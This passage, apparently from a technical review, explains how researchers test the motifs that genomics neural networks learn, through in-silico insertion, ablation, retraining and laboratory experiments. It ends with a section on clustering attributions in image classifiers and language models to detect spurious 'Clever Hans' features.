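effect = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(bᵢ with the pattern) − f(bᵢ)]

Suppose the network outputs the natural logarithm of the total count, and its outputs for three backgrounds are 2.0, 2.6 and 1.7. With the pattern inserted, the outputs are 3.1, 3.2 and 3.0. The differences are 1.1, 0.6 and 1.3, which average 1.0, so the pattern multiplies the predicted count by about 2.7. The second background may already contain something that raises the output, which is why a single background is not enough. Nagai and colleagues call averaging the differences over many backgrounds global importance analysis.

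The backgrounds should resemble real inputs in their base composition. ChromBPNet's developers match the proportion of G and C to that of accessible regions. They also run the network on the reverse complement of each sequence, flip the resulting profile, and average it with the original sequence's profile. They do this because a network can give slightly different predictions for the two strands of the same DNA.

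A pattern is an average, so the tester also has to choose a specific string to insert. To test the enzyme patterns, the researchers used the string that fits each pattern best. This gives a clear signal, but most sites in the genome are weaker. Inserting a shuffled copy of the string is a useful control, because any insertion overwrites part of the background and may change the background's composition.

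For ChromBPNet, the averaged output is a whole profile, which its developers call a marginal footprint. When they inserted the Tn5 patterns, the uncorrected profiles changed and the corrected ones did not, which supports the TF-MoDISco results.

They also inserted the GATA1 motif into the GM12878 model's input sequences as a negative control, since these cells do not produce GATA factors. The corrected model showed no footprint, but the uncorrected model showed one identical to that of the small network that had learned only Tn5's sequence bias. The motif therefore passed the insertion test in the uncorrected model only because its letters affect how Tn5 inserts DNA.

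Insertion tests can also show whether two motifs work together. In IMR90 lung cells, TF-MoDISco had found a composite pattern with a FOS site next to a TEAD site. The composite's footprint was stronger than the sum of the two separate motifs' footprints. Changing the spacing or orientation of the sites removed the extra effect. BPNet networks trained on FOS binding data from the same cells behaved the same way.

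### Pairs of motifs at different distances

Avsec and colleagues used insertion to study distance systematically. They placed motif A in random sequences and recorded the height h_A of the predicted binding peak for its factor. They then placed motif A in a new set of random sequences with motif B a chosen distance away, and measured the peak at the same position, h_AB. The ratio

h_AB / h_A

is above 1 if B increases binding at A. Before computing it, they corrected h_AB for signal spilling over from B's own peak. They repeated this over a range of distances, then swapped the roles of the two motifs.

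The curves differed between pairs, and some effects went in only one direction. A Sox2 motif increased predicted Nanog binding nearby, but a Nanog motif did not increase Sox2 binding. The effect on Nanog was strongest within 35 bases, the range over which two bound proteins might touch, and it rose and fell with the turns of the DNA helix. The Oct4–Sox2 motif increased the predicted binding of Sox2, Nanog and, to a lesser extent, Klf4 from as far as 150 bases away, with little effect in return. Because 150 bases is about the length wound around one nucleosome, Avsec and colleagues suggest that Oct4 and Sox2 open the DNA for the other factors.

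A contribution weight matrix contains none of this information. TF-MoDISco can represent a fixed spacing as a composite pattern, but a preference that changes gradually with distance can be found only by varying the distance. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* found both kinds of rule in its networks for fetal cells, with some pairs requiring an exact spacing and orientation and others working in flexible arrangements.

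### Removing and exchanging patterns

Ablation is the opposite of insertion. The tester takes a sequence that contains the pattern, replaces the pattern with other bases, and records how much the output changes. Nagai and colleagues describe ablation as a test of whether a feature is necessary and insertion as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two can disagree, as two invented networks show. Each has an output of either 0 or 1:

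| What the network computes | Effect of inserting A where neither motif is present | Effect of removing A where A and B are present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if either A or B is present | +1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both A and B are present | 0 | −1 |

Both networks use motif A, but a tester who ran only one of the two experiments would miss it in one of the networks. A tester can distinguish the two cases by removing or inserting A and B together as well as separately.

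Replacing a pattern with random bases can create a new motif, so it is safer to average over several random replacements. Masking with Ns avoids this problem, but only if the network gives a negative prediction for a fully masked input.

Zhou and colleagues used deletion curves to compare attribution methods. With one of their networks, the predictions for CTCF fell fastest when they masked the positions that *in silico* mutagenesis ranked highest. This method has an advantage in this test because it also works by changing bases. For SP1 and TBP, the predictions stayed high through most of the test with all five methods. They conclude that none of the methods reliably identified the features behind these predictions. However, Han and Kim's checks suggest that the network was not using the motif, in which case there may have been no small set of decisive positions to find.

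A third option is to swap one pattern for another. Rakowski and Lippert (2026), in *Multiple instance fine-mapping*, trained a network on results from more than 13,000 genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a given trait. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so the results often don't show which one affects the trait. The network takes the 512 bases around a variant and predicts whether that variant affects a trait.

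TF-MoDISco found 161 patterns in this network, 67 with positive scores and 94 with negative ones. Only 20 of the positive patterns and 49 of the negative ones matched a known motif. Several motifs, including the one for the transcription factor ARID3A, matched patterns of both signs. A catalogue search gives these patterns the same name, although they have opposite effects on the prediction.

Rakowski and Lippert paired each of the three leading positive ARID3A patterns with each of the three leading negative ones, which made nine pairs. They lined up the patterns in each pair by their match to the ARID3A motif. Wherever the negative pattern had one base with a frequency above 0.4, they copied that base into the sequences that contained the positive pattern, and they also did this in the other direction, from positive to negative.

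| Sequences | Average prediction before | Average prediction after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive pattern, replaced by negative | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Negative pattern, replaced by positive | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Both changes are in the expected direction, so the network responds to the differences between the patterns. But the two groups of sequences started 0.37 apart, and the exchanges closed only 16% and 8% of that gap. Most of the difference must come from the rest of the sequence.

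Rakowski and Lippert conclude that a suitable context is necessary but not sufficient for the network to classify a variant as causal. "Necessary" seems too strong for an average drop of 0.06. But the standard deviation rose from 0.03 to 0.08, so the exchange may have had a large effect on some sequences and almost none on others. The drop could also have come from adding the negative pattern, destroying the positive one, or both. Replacing the positive pattern with random bases would separate the two effects.

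### Sequences unlike the training data

All of these tests use sequences that do not exist in nature, and a network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. Nagai and colleagues note that many networks predict well on ordinary genomic sequences but give inconsistent results on altered ones.

The objection is serious for BPNet, because Avsec and colleagues trained it on regions where at least one of their four factors binds. The genome contains many isolated copies of each motif that no protein occupies, but BPNet's training data included few of them, so it might overestimate the effect of a single perfect motif in random DNA. ChromBPNet's training data include one background region for every ten accessible regions, but its developers still warn that a variant that creates an isolated motif in background DNA could lead to a spurious prediction. They have also seen networks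 trained on many cell types at once learn features that make predictions for altered sequences unreliable.

A network's response to strange DNA is a fact about the network, but the tester usually wants to know what the network does with real sequences, which it may process differently. Averaging over backgrounds does not solve this problem, because it cancels the peculiarities of individual backgrounds but not a problem that they all share.

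Avsec and colleagues gave a better answer by repeating their distance experiment in real DNA. They took pairs of motif instances from the genome, replaced one motif with random bases while leaving the rest of the sequence natural, and measured how the predicted binding at the other changed. The effects depended on distance and direction in much the same way as in the random sequences, so the earlier findings are unlikely to come from the artificial backgrounds.

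But the effects were smaller in real DNA. Avsec and colleagues suggest this is because natural sites are weaker than the ideal motifs they inserted, and because other motifs nearby may compensate for the one removed. So the size of an effect in random DNA does not reliably predict its size in the genome.

Negative controls can also check that a network doesn't respond to every motif placed in an artificial sequence. The corrected ChromBPNet model for B cells showed no footprint for GATA1. Similarly, the HNF4A motif produced a footprint in the model for liver cells, where that factor is active, but not in the models for the other cell lines. Laboratory experiments, such as the DNA editing mentioned earlier, can test the networks' predictions.

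### Whether the same patterns return

Attribution scores can differ between equally accurate training runs, as Han and Kim found. A pattern that appears in only one run may reflect that run more than the data.

The usual check is to train several networks, each with a different part of the genome left out. Avsec and colleagues trained five, and all five gave broadly the same motifs, similar curves for the effect of distance between motifs, and the same spacing of about 10.5 bases between Nanog sites. Such networks are not fully independent. If each of five networks leaves out a different fifth of the data, any two share three quarters of their training examples.

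The ChromBPNet study varied the amount of data instead. It retrained the model on random subsets of its largest ATAC-seq dataset, which had 572 million reads (the short DNA sequences that the experiment produces). The models recovered a stable share of the original motif instances down to 25 million reads, but with 5 million they missed many instances of the rarest motifs. A rare pattern's failure to reappear after retraining is therefore only weak evidence against it.

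Few studies check whether a second attribution method gives the same result. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers that interpret machine learning models, and found that 86% used a single method. They recommend using at least three methods of different kinds and treating strong disagreement between them as a warning sign.

Their own comparison, in which five methods agreed poorly, covered individual positions, not clustered patterns. The methods could agree better on patterns, because averaging many seqlets reduces noise. In the earlier example of ribosome load, gradient × input and DeepLIFT led to the same motifs. But averaging removes only errors that differ from site to site, so a method that makes the same error at every site will produce a pattern that looks clean but is wrong.

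### Choosing networks with consistent scores

Accurate networks can have unstable attribution scores because accuracy depends on the output, while many attribution methods depend on how steeply the output changes. For example, the functions x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, so a test of accuracy would hardly distinguish them. But the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11. Nagai and colleagues explain that networks can develop this kind of roughness by fitting noise in the training data.

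*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) proposes two measures for choosing among accurate networks. Both measure whether high attribution scores keep falling on the same short patterns across many sequences, and neither requires knowing the true motifs.

The simpler one takes the top 10% of positions in each sequence and counts the six-base strings there. It then compares their frequencies P with their frequencies Q in the full sequences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

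D = Σ P(string) log[P(string)/Q(string)]

If high scores fall at random, P and Q are about the same, so D is close to zero. D rises if high scores fall on motifs, because a few strings become much more common at the high-scoring positions. For example, suppose there are only four possible strings, all equally common in the full sequences. If their frequencies at the high-scoring positions are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, D is 0.64 bits.

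The other measure uses the scores themselves. It averages the scores for each of the four bases over three neighbouring positions and treats the result as a direction in space. If the network responds repeatedly to the same motifs, these directions form tight clusters.

Majdandzic and colleagues trained 390 networks on sequences with planted motifs and kept the 327 with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.97. For each network, they divided the average score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This ratio varied widely and did not correlate with accuracy. Both consistency measures tended to rise with the ratio.

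Among 26 networks trained on real accessibility data, the most accurate did not have the most consistent attribution scores. Known motifs were easier to see in more consistent scores, but this was a judgement by eye on a few examples.

Neither measure gives a network a higher score for learning more motifs. Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many. Choosing the most consistent network could therefore shorten the list of patterns that TF-MoDISco finds.

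### Training for stable scores

Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (2020), change the training itself. They add a penalty to the usual measure of prediction error:

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

At each step of training, the program computes gradient-based attribution scores and applies a Fourier transform, which expresses the scores along the sequence as a sum of waves. Slow waves make up broad bumps, such as a run of high scores across a motif. Fast waves make up isolated spikes. If mᵢ is the share of the total magnitude in wave i, the penalty is

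1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 1 for waves slow enough to fit a motif of six or seven bases, and smaller for faster ones. If 70% of the magnitude is in slow waves and the other 30% has an average weight of 0.4, the penalty is 1 − (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.18. The penalty does not depend on how many motifs there are or where they lie.

Tseng and colleagues trained networks with and without the penalty and compared the attribution scores of networks that had started from different random weights. They also compared networks trained on all the data with networks trained on 1% of it. Their similarity measure is a form of continuous Jaccard similarity that can go far above 1, so only the comparisons matter. Here are four of their eight tests:

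| Network | Different starts, no penalty | Different starts, with penalty | All data vs 1%, no penalty | All data vs 1%, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 binding, yes or no | 95.6 | 134.3 | 29.8 | 42.0 |
| SPI1 binding, profile | 332.9 | 405.6 | 77.6 | 233.1 |
| K562 accessibility, yes or no | 121.1 | 197.5 | 48.3 | 67.2 |
| K562 accessibility, profile | 210.2 | 236.0 | 31.4 | 121.3 |

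Across all eight tests, the penalty raised the similarity between different starts by 6% to 63%. It also slightly improved the accuracy of the yes-or-no networks, from 88.0% to 88.3% for SPI1.

Smoothing alone might make scores more alike, so the effect on recovered motifs is better evidence. In a network that predicts Nanog binding profiles, TF-MoDISco found two known Nanog motifs with the penalty and neither without it. In simulated sequences with planted SPI1 motifs, the penalty raised the share of attribution on the motifs from 22% to 66%. Tseng and colleagues measured all of this with DeepSHAP, whereas the penalty used gradients, so the improvement extended beyond the scores that the training had targeted.

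The penalty can't help explain an already trained network, because training with it produces a different one. It also builds in the assumption that short motifs are what matters. In simulations where sequences with SPI1 sites also had more G and C in the background, the penalised networks relied less on this difference, even though it was informative. That is useful for finding motifs, but it makes patterns from such a network weaker evidence of what an ordinary network would have learned from the same data.

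### Why a stable pattern can still be wrong

Tn5's preferences produce very stable patterns. The ChromBPNet paper reports no clear difference between the Tn5 patterns learned from liver cells and those learned from B cells, and a bias network trained on the liver cells could even correct the B-cell data. Retraining from a new random start or on a different part of the genome would not have removed these patterns, because the same enzyme produced all the data.

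Repeating the training can expose accidents of training but not errors in the data. Exposing data errors requires changing their likely source, for example by using an experiment with a different enzyme. ChromBPNet's developers compared ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, which use different enzymes, in K562 cells. They used a distance that is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap. The average distance was 0.81 between the measured profiles, 0.58 between the uncorrected predictions, and 0.26 between the predictions corrected for enzyme preference. The corrected models also gave very similar motifs for the two experiments, and a motif that appears with both enzymes is unlikely to come from the preference of either.

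The choice of negative examples can lead every network to make the same error. Zhou and colleagues matched their unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length, but did not report matching them by base composition. If a network for SP1 relies on CG pairs instead of the motif, every network retrained on the same examples could do the same. Inserting the motif could also seem to confirm that the network uses it, since any string with many CG pairs would raise the output, whether or not SP1 binds it. A shuffled copy of the motif with as many CG pairs would raise the output too, which would show that the network was not using the motif.

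## Laboratory tests of recovered patterns

A laboratory experiment can expose errors that recur when the network is retrained, because it compares a recovered pattern with what happens in cells. It tests the training data, the network, the attribution method, the clustering and the search for instances together. If mutating a predicted site has the predicted effect, every step worked well enough for that site. If the mutation has no effect, the network may have learned something false, the attribution scores may have marked the wrong bases, TF-MoDISco may have mixed two motifs, or the experiment itself may have failed.

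*Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* lists several ways to test what a network has learned. Researchers can edit DNA in living cells with CRISPR, reduce the amount of a transcription factor, or build synthetic enhancers. They can also run reporter assays, in which they attach a piece of DNA to a gene whose product is easy to see, then measure how strongly the DNA switches that gene on.

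### Measured binding at predicted sites

Avsec and colleagues compared BPNet with MEME and HOMER to show that BPNet's motif instances coincide with clear binding more often. They ranked each method's instances on three held-out chromosomes, using contribution scores for BPNet and weight-matrix scores for the other two. They then counted how many of the top instances had a strong ChIP-nexus footprint, the sharp peak in the data where a protein sits on its site.

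A footprint counted as strong if its height was above the 90th percentile for BPNet's own instances. Only about a tenth of those instances can pass, so the test can be used to compare how well the methods rank sites, but not to estimate what share of BPNet's instances are real.

BPNet's input regions were centred on the strongest binding, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Avsec and colleagues therefore included a version in which they shifted the regions at random by up to 200 bases. For Nanog, they also measured the footprints with a second antibody, in data they had not used for training.

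BPNet's advantage over weight matrices doesn't necessarily come from better patterns, because its contribution scores depend on the surrounding 1,000 bases, while a weight matrix scores only the site. Another comparison isolates the effect of what the network is trained to predict. Avsec and colleagues replaced BPNet with a network trained only to classify regions as bound or unbound, and again used TF-MoDISco to find its motifs. Fewer of its top motif instances had strong footprints, so training BPNet on detailed binding profiles must have helped.

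*Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* adds a well-matched negative control. Its ChromBPNet network was trained on accessibility data from mouse stem cells, without any binding data. Even the weaker Oct4–Sox2 instances identified using this network had clear footprints for both proteins. The researchers then scanned the same regions with a weight matrix and excluded the sites that the network-based method had also found. The 5,000 best remaining matches showed almost no specific binding. Since these sites also matched the motif, the network must have learned something else that distinguishes bound sites from unbound ones.

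*CREsted* compared the sites its network identified in human blood cells with ChIP-seq data for eight factors. Precision averaged 0.75, but recall was low. The paper suggests that many ChIP-seq peaks come from proteins that touch the DNA only through another protein. For every factor except GATA3, recall was much higher on sites that the UniBind database predicts to be directly bound. This fits the explanation, but UniBind selects sites partly by their motifs, which makes them easier for any motif-based method to find.

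The same network recovered every site that earlier experiments had confirmed in two well-studied enhancers. It also marked extra sites, which could be errors or real sites that nobody had tested. In a third enhancer, where many sites overlap within 50 bases, it missed three known ones.

### Proteins the network never saw, and proteins removed from cells

BPNet's patterns included motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, although the training data covered neither protein. Avsec and colleagues tested the patterns and the protein names assigned to them by running new ChIP-nexus experiments on both proteins. Zic3 had a strong average footprint at its predicted sites, while Esrrb had a more diffuse signal.

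Avsec and colleagues count both results as validation, but the Esrrb result is weaker. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret a sharp footprint as direct binding and a fuzzy one as a sign that another protein holds the factor in place. An average can also look convincing when only some of the sites are bound.

Removing a protein tests whether its binding sites affect anything besides binding. Avsec and colleagues used another group's data on cells depleted of Oct4 or Sox2 to select regions that became less accessible after the loss of one protein but not the other. These regions contained more of the Oct4–Sox2 and Sox2 instances ranked highest by BPNet than of those ranked highest by MEME or HOMER.

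This test is more independent than the footprint test because it uses a different kind of measurement from a different laboratory. It is also less precise. Removing Oct4 affects thousands of sites at once and can change the levels of other proteins, so a region may become less accessible without containing an Oct4 site.

*CREsted* made a similar comparison around one gene, *Tcf3*. The researchers mutated the predicted EBF1 sites on the computer and compared the resulting predictions with accessibility in mouse B-cell precursors lacking EBF1. They report that the comparison supports the predicted sites.

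### Editing single motifs

CRISPR makes it possible to change one motif and leave the rest of the genome alone. Avsec and colleagues chose a region of mouse chromosome 10 with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 bases apart. They changed two bases in one motif or the other, grew three separate cell lines, or clones, for each edit, and measured the binding of both proteins:

| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
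|---|---|---|
| Sox2 (TTG to AGG) | Footprint lost | Almost gone near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog (TGA to GGC) | No noticeable change | Footprint lost, nearby binding reduced |

BPNet had predicted all four results. The most informative is that Sox2 binding did not change when the Nanog motif was lost. A network that had learned only that the two proteins occur together might have predicted a drop in Sox2 binding as well. BPNet's training data included chromosome 10, so its accurate prediction for the unedited region is weak evidence, but the data contained no measurements from the edited cells.

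The experiment covers only one region, so the three clones show that the measurement is repeatable but not that the rule holds elsewhere. Avsec and colleagues chose the region because it had both motifs and the periodic Nanog binding they wanted to test. They recommend such experiments for "the most interesting and promising observations". They did not make a matching two-base change at a site that BPNet scored as unimportant. The unchanged Sox2 binding is a partial substitute for this control, since it shows that an edit in this region does not disturb everything nearby.

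*Cooperativity enables widespread role* later edited a weak Oct4–Sox2 motif in what appears to be the same enhancer. The motif differed from the ideal sequence at five of its 15 positions. Changing two bases significantly reduced accessibility around the motif, though the measured effect differed slightly from the prediction. The researchers also edited two Sox2 motifs, one at a time, in a second enhancer near the gene *Akr1cl*. Together, the two studies cover only two or three regions.

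Studies often test striking cases. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* selected regions for its reporter assays and CRISPR edits based on high binding of the three proteins under study and relevant target genes. This makes sense when each experiment takes months, because a weak site may have an effect too small to measure, but the success rate then applies only to sites like those tested.

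Suppose a method returns 1,000 instances, and 90% of the 50 with the highest scores are functional, but only half of the other 950 are. Testing ten of the top 50 would confirm about nine, although only 52% of all the instances are functional. Testing a random sample, or some instances from each level of score, would give a fairer estimate.

### Mutating every part of an enhancer

Kosicki, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutagenesis Sensitivity Mapping of Human Enhancers In Vivo*, avoided this problem by mutating every part of the enhancers they tested. They divided seven human enhancers, active in the embryonic brain, heart, face or limbs, into 167 blocks of 12 bases. In each block they swapped A with G and C with T, either alone or together with other blocks, and then put the altered enhancers, together with a reporter gene, into mouse embryos. Because the blocks did not depend on any prediction,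 those without a predicted site serve as controls.

Many blocks at the ends of the enhancers were dispensable. Mutating the 108 blocks between the outermost ones that mattered reduced activity in 60% of cases, increased or extended it in 9%, and had no visible effect in 31%.

Kosicki and colleagues trained ChromBPNet networks on 29 accessibility datasets from relevant tissues and chose the best-fitting network for each enhancer. They used DeepLIFT to find dense runs of high attribution scores. Each run is a predicted site in a single enhancer, so the study tests the networks and the scores more than the clustering.

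They then looked for sites that this first search had missed. Some were weak motifs that became visible only after a simulated single-base change strengthened them. Others appeared when the researchers used networks trained on a different tissue.

| Search | Predicted sites | Sites in blocks that mattered | Functional blocks found, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting network only | 15 | 14 (93%) | 19 (36%) |
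| With weak motifs and other tissues | 25 | 22 (88%) | 30 (57%) |

The paper gives the last figure as 59%, as does the journal version, *In vivo mapping of mutagenesis sensitivity of human enhancers* (2025).

The networks probably did better than chance, but by less than their 93% success rate suggests, because the enhancers are so dense with functional sequence that guesses would also do well. A site placed at random in a single block of the core would have a 60% chance of landing in one whose mutation reduces activity. If it straddled two blocks, and the blocks were independent, it would have an 84% chance of touching at least one such block. Some of the predicted sites must have straddled blocks, since 15 sites touched 19 functional ones.

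Smaller mutations gave better evidence because they were less likely than 12-base mutations to damage something else by accident. Kosicki and colleagues changed one or two bases in seven of the 15 predicted sites, and activity fell every time. In one heart enhancer, a single change in a GATA motif abolished activity in the left ventricle, as mutating the whole block had. Matching changes at low-scoring bases in the same blocks would have made the result stronger.

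The choice of networks also makes the results look better. Kosicki and colleagues picked the networks whose predictions best fitted the mouse experiments, and used the same experiments to judge the sites. Someone studying a new enhancer would not have mouse results to guide that choice. The study also left out two brain enhancers because no network from a relevant tissue fitted well. Across all seven enhancers, about 75 of the 108 core blocks were functional. If the functional blocks in the two excluded enhancers counted as missed, the share of functional blocks found would fall from 57% to about 40%.

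One heart enhancer contains a weak MEF2 site with low attribution scores. A seqlet caller would probably miss it, yet changing one of its bases reduced the enhancer's activity as much as mutating the whole block.

The face and limb enhancer shows how training data can limit which sites a network reveals. A network trained on limb tissue did not reveal a site for the repressor SNAI, but one trained on hindbrain did. Mutating a single base in this site caused a major gain of activity. The limb network had little chance of learning the site's role because the repressor's effect appeared in a tissue outside its training data.

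### Building enhancers from motifs

Mutating a binding site tests whether an enhancer needs it, while building a new enhancer from a set of sites tests whether those sites are enough. *System-wide extraction of cis-regulatory rules*, the TF-MINDI paper, aims to address both questions. It extracts combinations of binding sites for several cell types, including neurons and neural crest cells, from networks trained on data from a human embryo and from lab-grown neural tissue. It describes these combinations as "necessary and sufficient to design enhancers". The evidence includes simulations, reporter assays and comparisons with zebrafish.

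Necessity is much harder to establish than sufficiency, because different combinations can have the same effect. The most informative reporter assay would measure both designs built from the rules and designs made directly by the network. If only the network's designs worked, the rules would be incomplete. If both kinds failed, either the network or the assay could be at fault.

Earlier work from the same laboratory shows how often a network's designs succeed. In *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*, Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues (2023) used a network trained on accessibility in the fruit fly brain. Starting from random sequences of 500 bases, they tested every possible single-base change on the computer, kept the one that most increased the prediction for Kenyon cells, a type of neuron, and repeated this 10 or 15 times. The changes mostly destroyed repressor binding sites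 that had arisen by chance and created sites for the activators Ey, Mef2 and Onecut.

Taskiran and colleagues then tested 13 randomly chosen designs in flies, and 10 were active in Kenyon cells. Starting from the same random sequences, they also made six designs for a type of glial cell, and four worked. Random sequences with few or no changes stayed inactive, which rules out the possibility that almost any DNA would have passed the test.

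The three failures for Kenyon cells are hard to interpret because the brains also lacked Dachshund, a protein that normally marks these cells, so the cells themselves may have been missing. If they were, the failures don't show whether the designs work.

Taskiran and colleagues also built enhancers directly from known motifs, which is closer to testing a rule. They placed sites for Ey, Mef2 and Onecut in random DNA, and found that a 49-base piece containing the three sites was enough to drive activity in Kenyon cells. However, they used the network to choose where to put each site, and motifs placed without that guidance might work less well.

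Researchers tested repressor motifs by adding them to working enhancers. They took three synthetic enhancers and three fly sequences that a few mutations had turned into enhancers, and created repressor sites between the activator sites. Every enhancer they tested lost all activity. The new mutations avoided the predicted activator sites, so accidental damage to those sites is unlikely to explain the loss.

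## Clustering attributions in image and language models, where no catalogue exists

TF-MoDISco works on DNA because a motif looks much the same wherever it occurs, so the program can cut out short stretches and slide them along each other to compare them. But a horse can appear at any size, angle or position in a photograph, and a language model may apply one rule to thousands of different words. There is also no catalogue of the patterns that image and language models should learn.

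Researchers who cluster attributions in image and language models usually group whole inputs by their attribution scores, without extracting or aligning seqlets. A person then looks through each cluster to work out what its members have in common.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find image classifiers that give right answers for wrong reasons. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

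SpRAy analyses one class of image at a time. For each image, it computes a heatmap that gives every pixel an attribution score, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the model's output back through the model and, at each layer, divides it among the inputs according to how much each contributed. SpRAy then shrinks each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the scores in each cell, and links each grid to its nearest neighbours.

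To suggest how many clusters there are, SpRAy uses the matrix

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of L is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so one looks instead for a run of small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called the eigengap. Here are three ways to link six heatmaps:

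| Links | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups of three | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| The same two groups, joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| Every heatmap linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |

In the first two rows, the largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two clusters, while in the third row it comes after the first, which suggests one. SpRAy rescales L so that classes with different numbers of images are comparable. If the groups overlap heavily, there is no clear jump and the user has to choose the number of clusters some other way.

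### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two models trained to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard test set. The first was a neural network, and the second was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the local texture of an image. Their average precision at recognising horses was similar, at 81.6% and 80.5% respectively.

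The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses formed four clusters. In one, the high scores fell on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, they fell on a small copyright tag in a lower corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website.

One tag cluster contained upright photographs and the other wide ones. The tag probably formed two clusters because it fell in different grid cells in each, and SpRAy compares grids cell by cell without shifting them into alignment. Clustering the photographs or the neural network's heatmaps suggested only one main group, so the tag clusters reflect something specific to the Fisher vector classifier.

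Editing the images confirmed this. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from the photograph, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. Removing the tag barely changed the output of the other model, a neural network.

They show these edits on only a few pictures, but the results on the whole test set support the same conclusion. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. The neural network did about equally well on both, so the tagged photographs were probably not just easier to classify.

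The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at heatmaps by hand, but SpRAy found an artefact in the neural network that they had missed. They had made each photograph square by repeating the pixels at its border, which for aeroplanes usually added bands of plain blue. In one cluster of aeroplane heatmaps, the high scores fell on these bands.

To test this, they tried five other ways of making the images square. All five lowered the average aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes, and filling the bands with random noise lowered it most. Sky-blue bands raised the score for photographs without aeroplanes. These results are better evidence than the edits to the tag because they cover the whole test set.

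### Searching a thousand classes and removing what turns up

ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, so reading eigenvalues class by class is impractical. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) automated this step by ranking classes according to how well their clusters separate, measured by comparing the spread between clusters with the spread within them.

They first tested the method with planted artefacts. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured 20% of the training images of one digit. They then coloured every test image to check whether the network had learned to rely on the colour.

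The coloured and uncoloured heatmaps separated clearly for six of the ten digits. For five of those six, the network's accuracy fell below 30% on the coloured test images, compared with 98% to 99% on ordinary ones. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, so SpRAy had little to find. But the network for 8 often classified other coloured digits as 8, and SpRAy missed this, which nobody would have known without the planted colour.

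For ImageNet, the researchers had to decide for themselves which classes contained artefacts. They examined the 20 classes with the highest separation scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a high score was a strong sign of an artefact. In the other two groups, the score predicted artefacts hardly better than guessing, so a low score does not show that a class is free of artefacts.

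The artefacts included mannequin heads in photographs of stoles and a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks. Anders and colleagues also clustered attribution scores for the network's hidden layers. These layers can represent an object in much the same way wherever it appears, which partly makes up for the lack of alignment. Near-identical pictures of laptop lids separated best at the input, while the clusters for swimming trunks, one of which consisted of men's upper bodies, separated best at a middle layer.

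They tried two ways to remove an artefact. One is to add it to images of every class and continue training, so that it no longer indicates any particular class. The other leaves the network's weights alone and edits its internal activations x. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the artefact, and z is the average activation for images without it, the edited activations are

x′ = x − (v·x)v + (v·z)v

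For example, if v = (1, 0), x = (5, 2) and z = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). The first number takes its usual value for clean images and the second stays the same. This also removes any useful information the network stores along v.

On the digits, some networks had been only 10% accurate when every image was coloured, but after retraining all the networks did nearly as well on coloured images as on ordinary ones. On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues pasted each artefact into every validation image and compared the retrained network with one given the same extra training without the artefact. Retraining clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons and with the cutting lines of jigsaw puzzles. It helped slightly with mannequin heads and hardly at all with the garbage truck watermark.

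The watermark had high attribution scores and formed a clearly separate cluster, but pasting it into other images hardly affected either network. The watermark may support the answer "garbage truck" without being strong enough to override the evidence for another class. A conspicuous cluster therefore doesn't show how much an artefact affects accuracy.

Tests at hidden layers gave more impressive results, but for these the researchers added the direction v to the activations instead of pasting in the artefact. They acknowledge that success does not show that v represents the intended artefact, so they also checked the heatmaps by eye.

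### Grouping a language model's predictions by their gradients

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to group these predictions by the skill used to make them, such as continuing a numbered list. They used gradients with respect to the model's weights, which show how a small change in each weight would change the error on one prediction. If two predictions use the same part of the model, their gradients should point in similar directions.

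The method scales each gradient to length 1 and computes the cosine c between every pair. It converts each cosine to a similarity of 1 − arccos(c)/π, which is 1 for identical directions and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. It then applies spectral clustering, the same family of methods that SpRAy uses. The user chooses the number of clusters.

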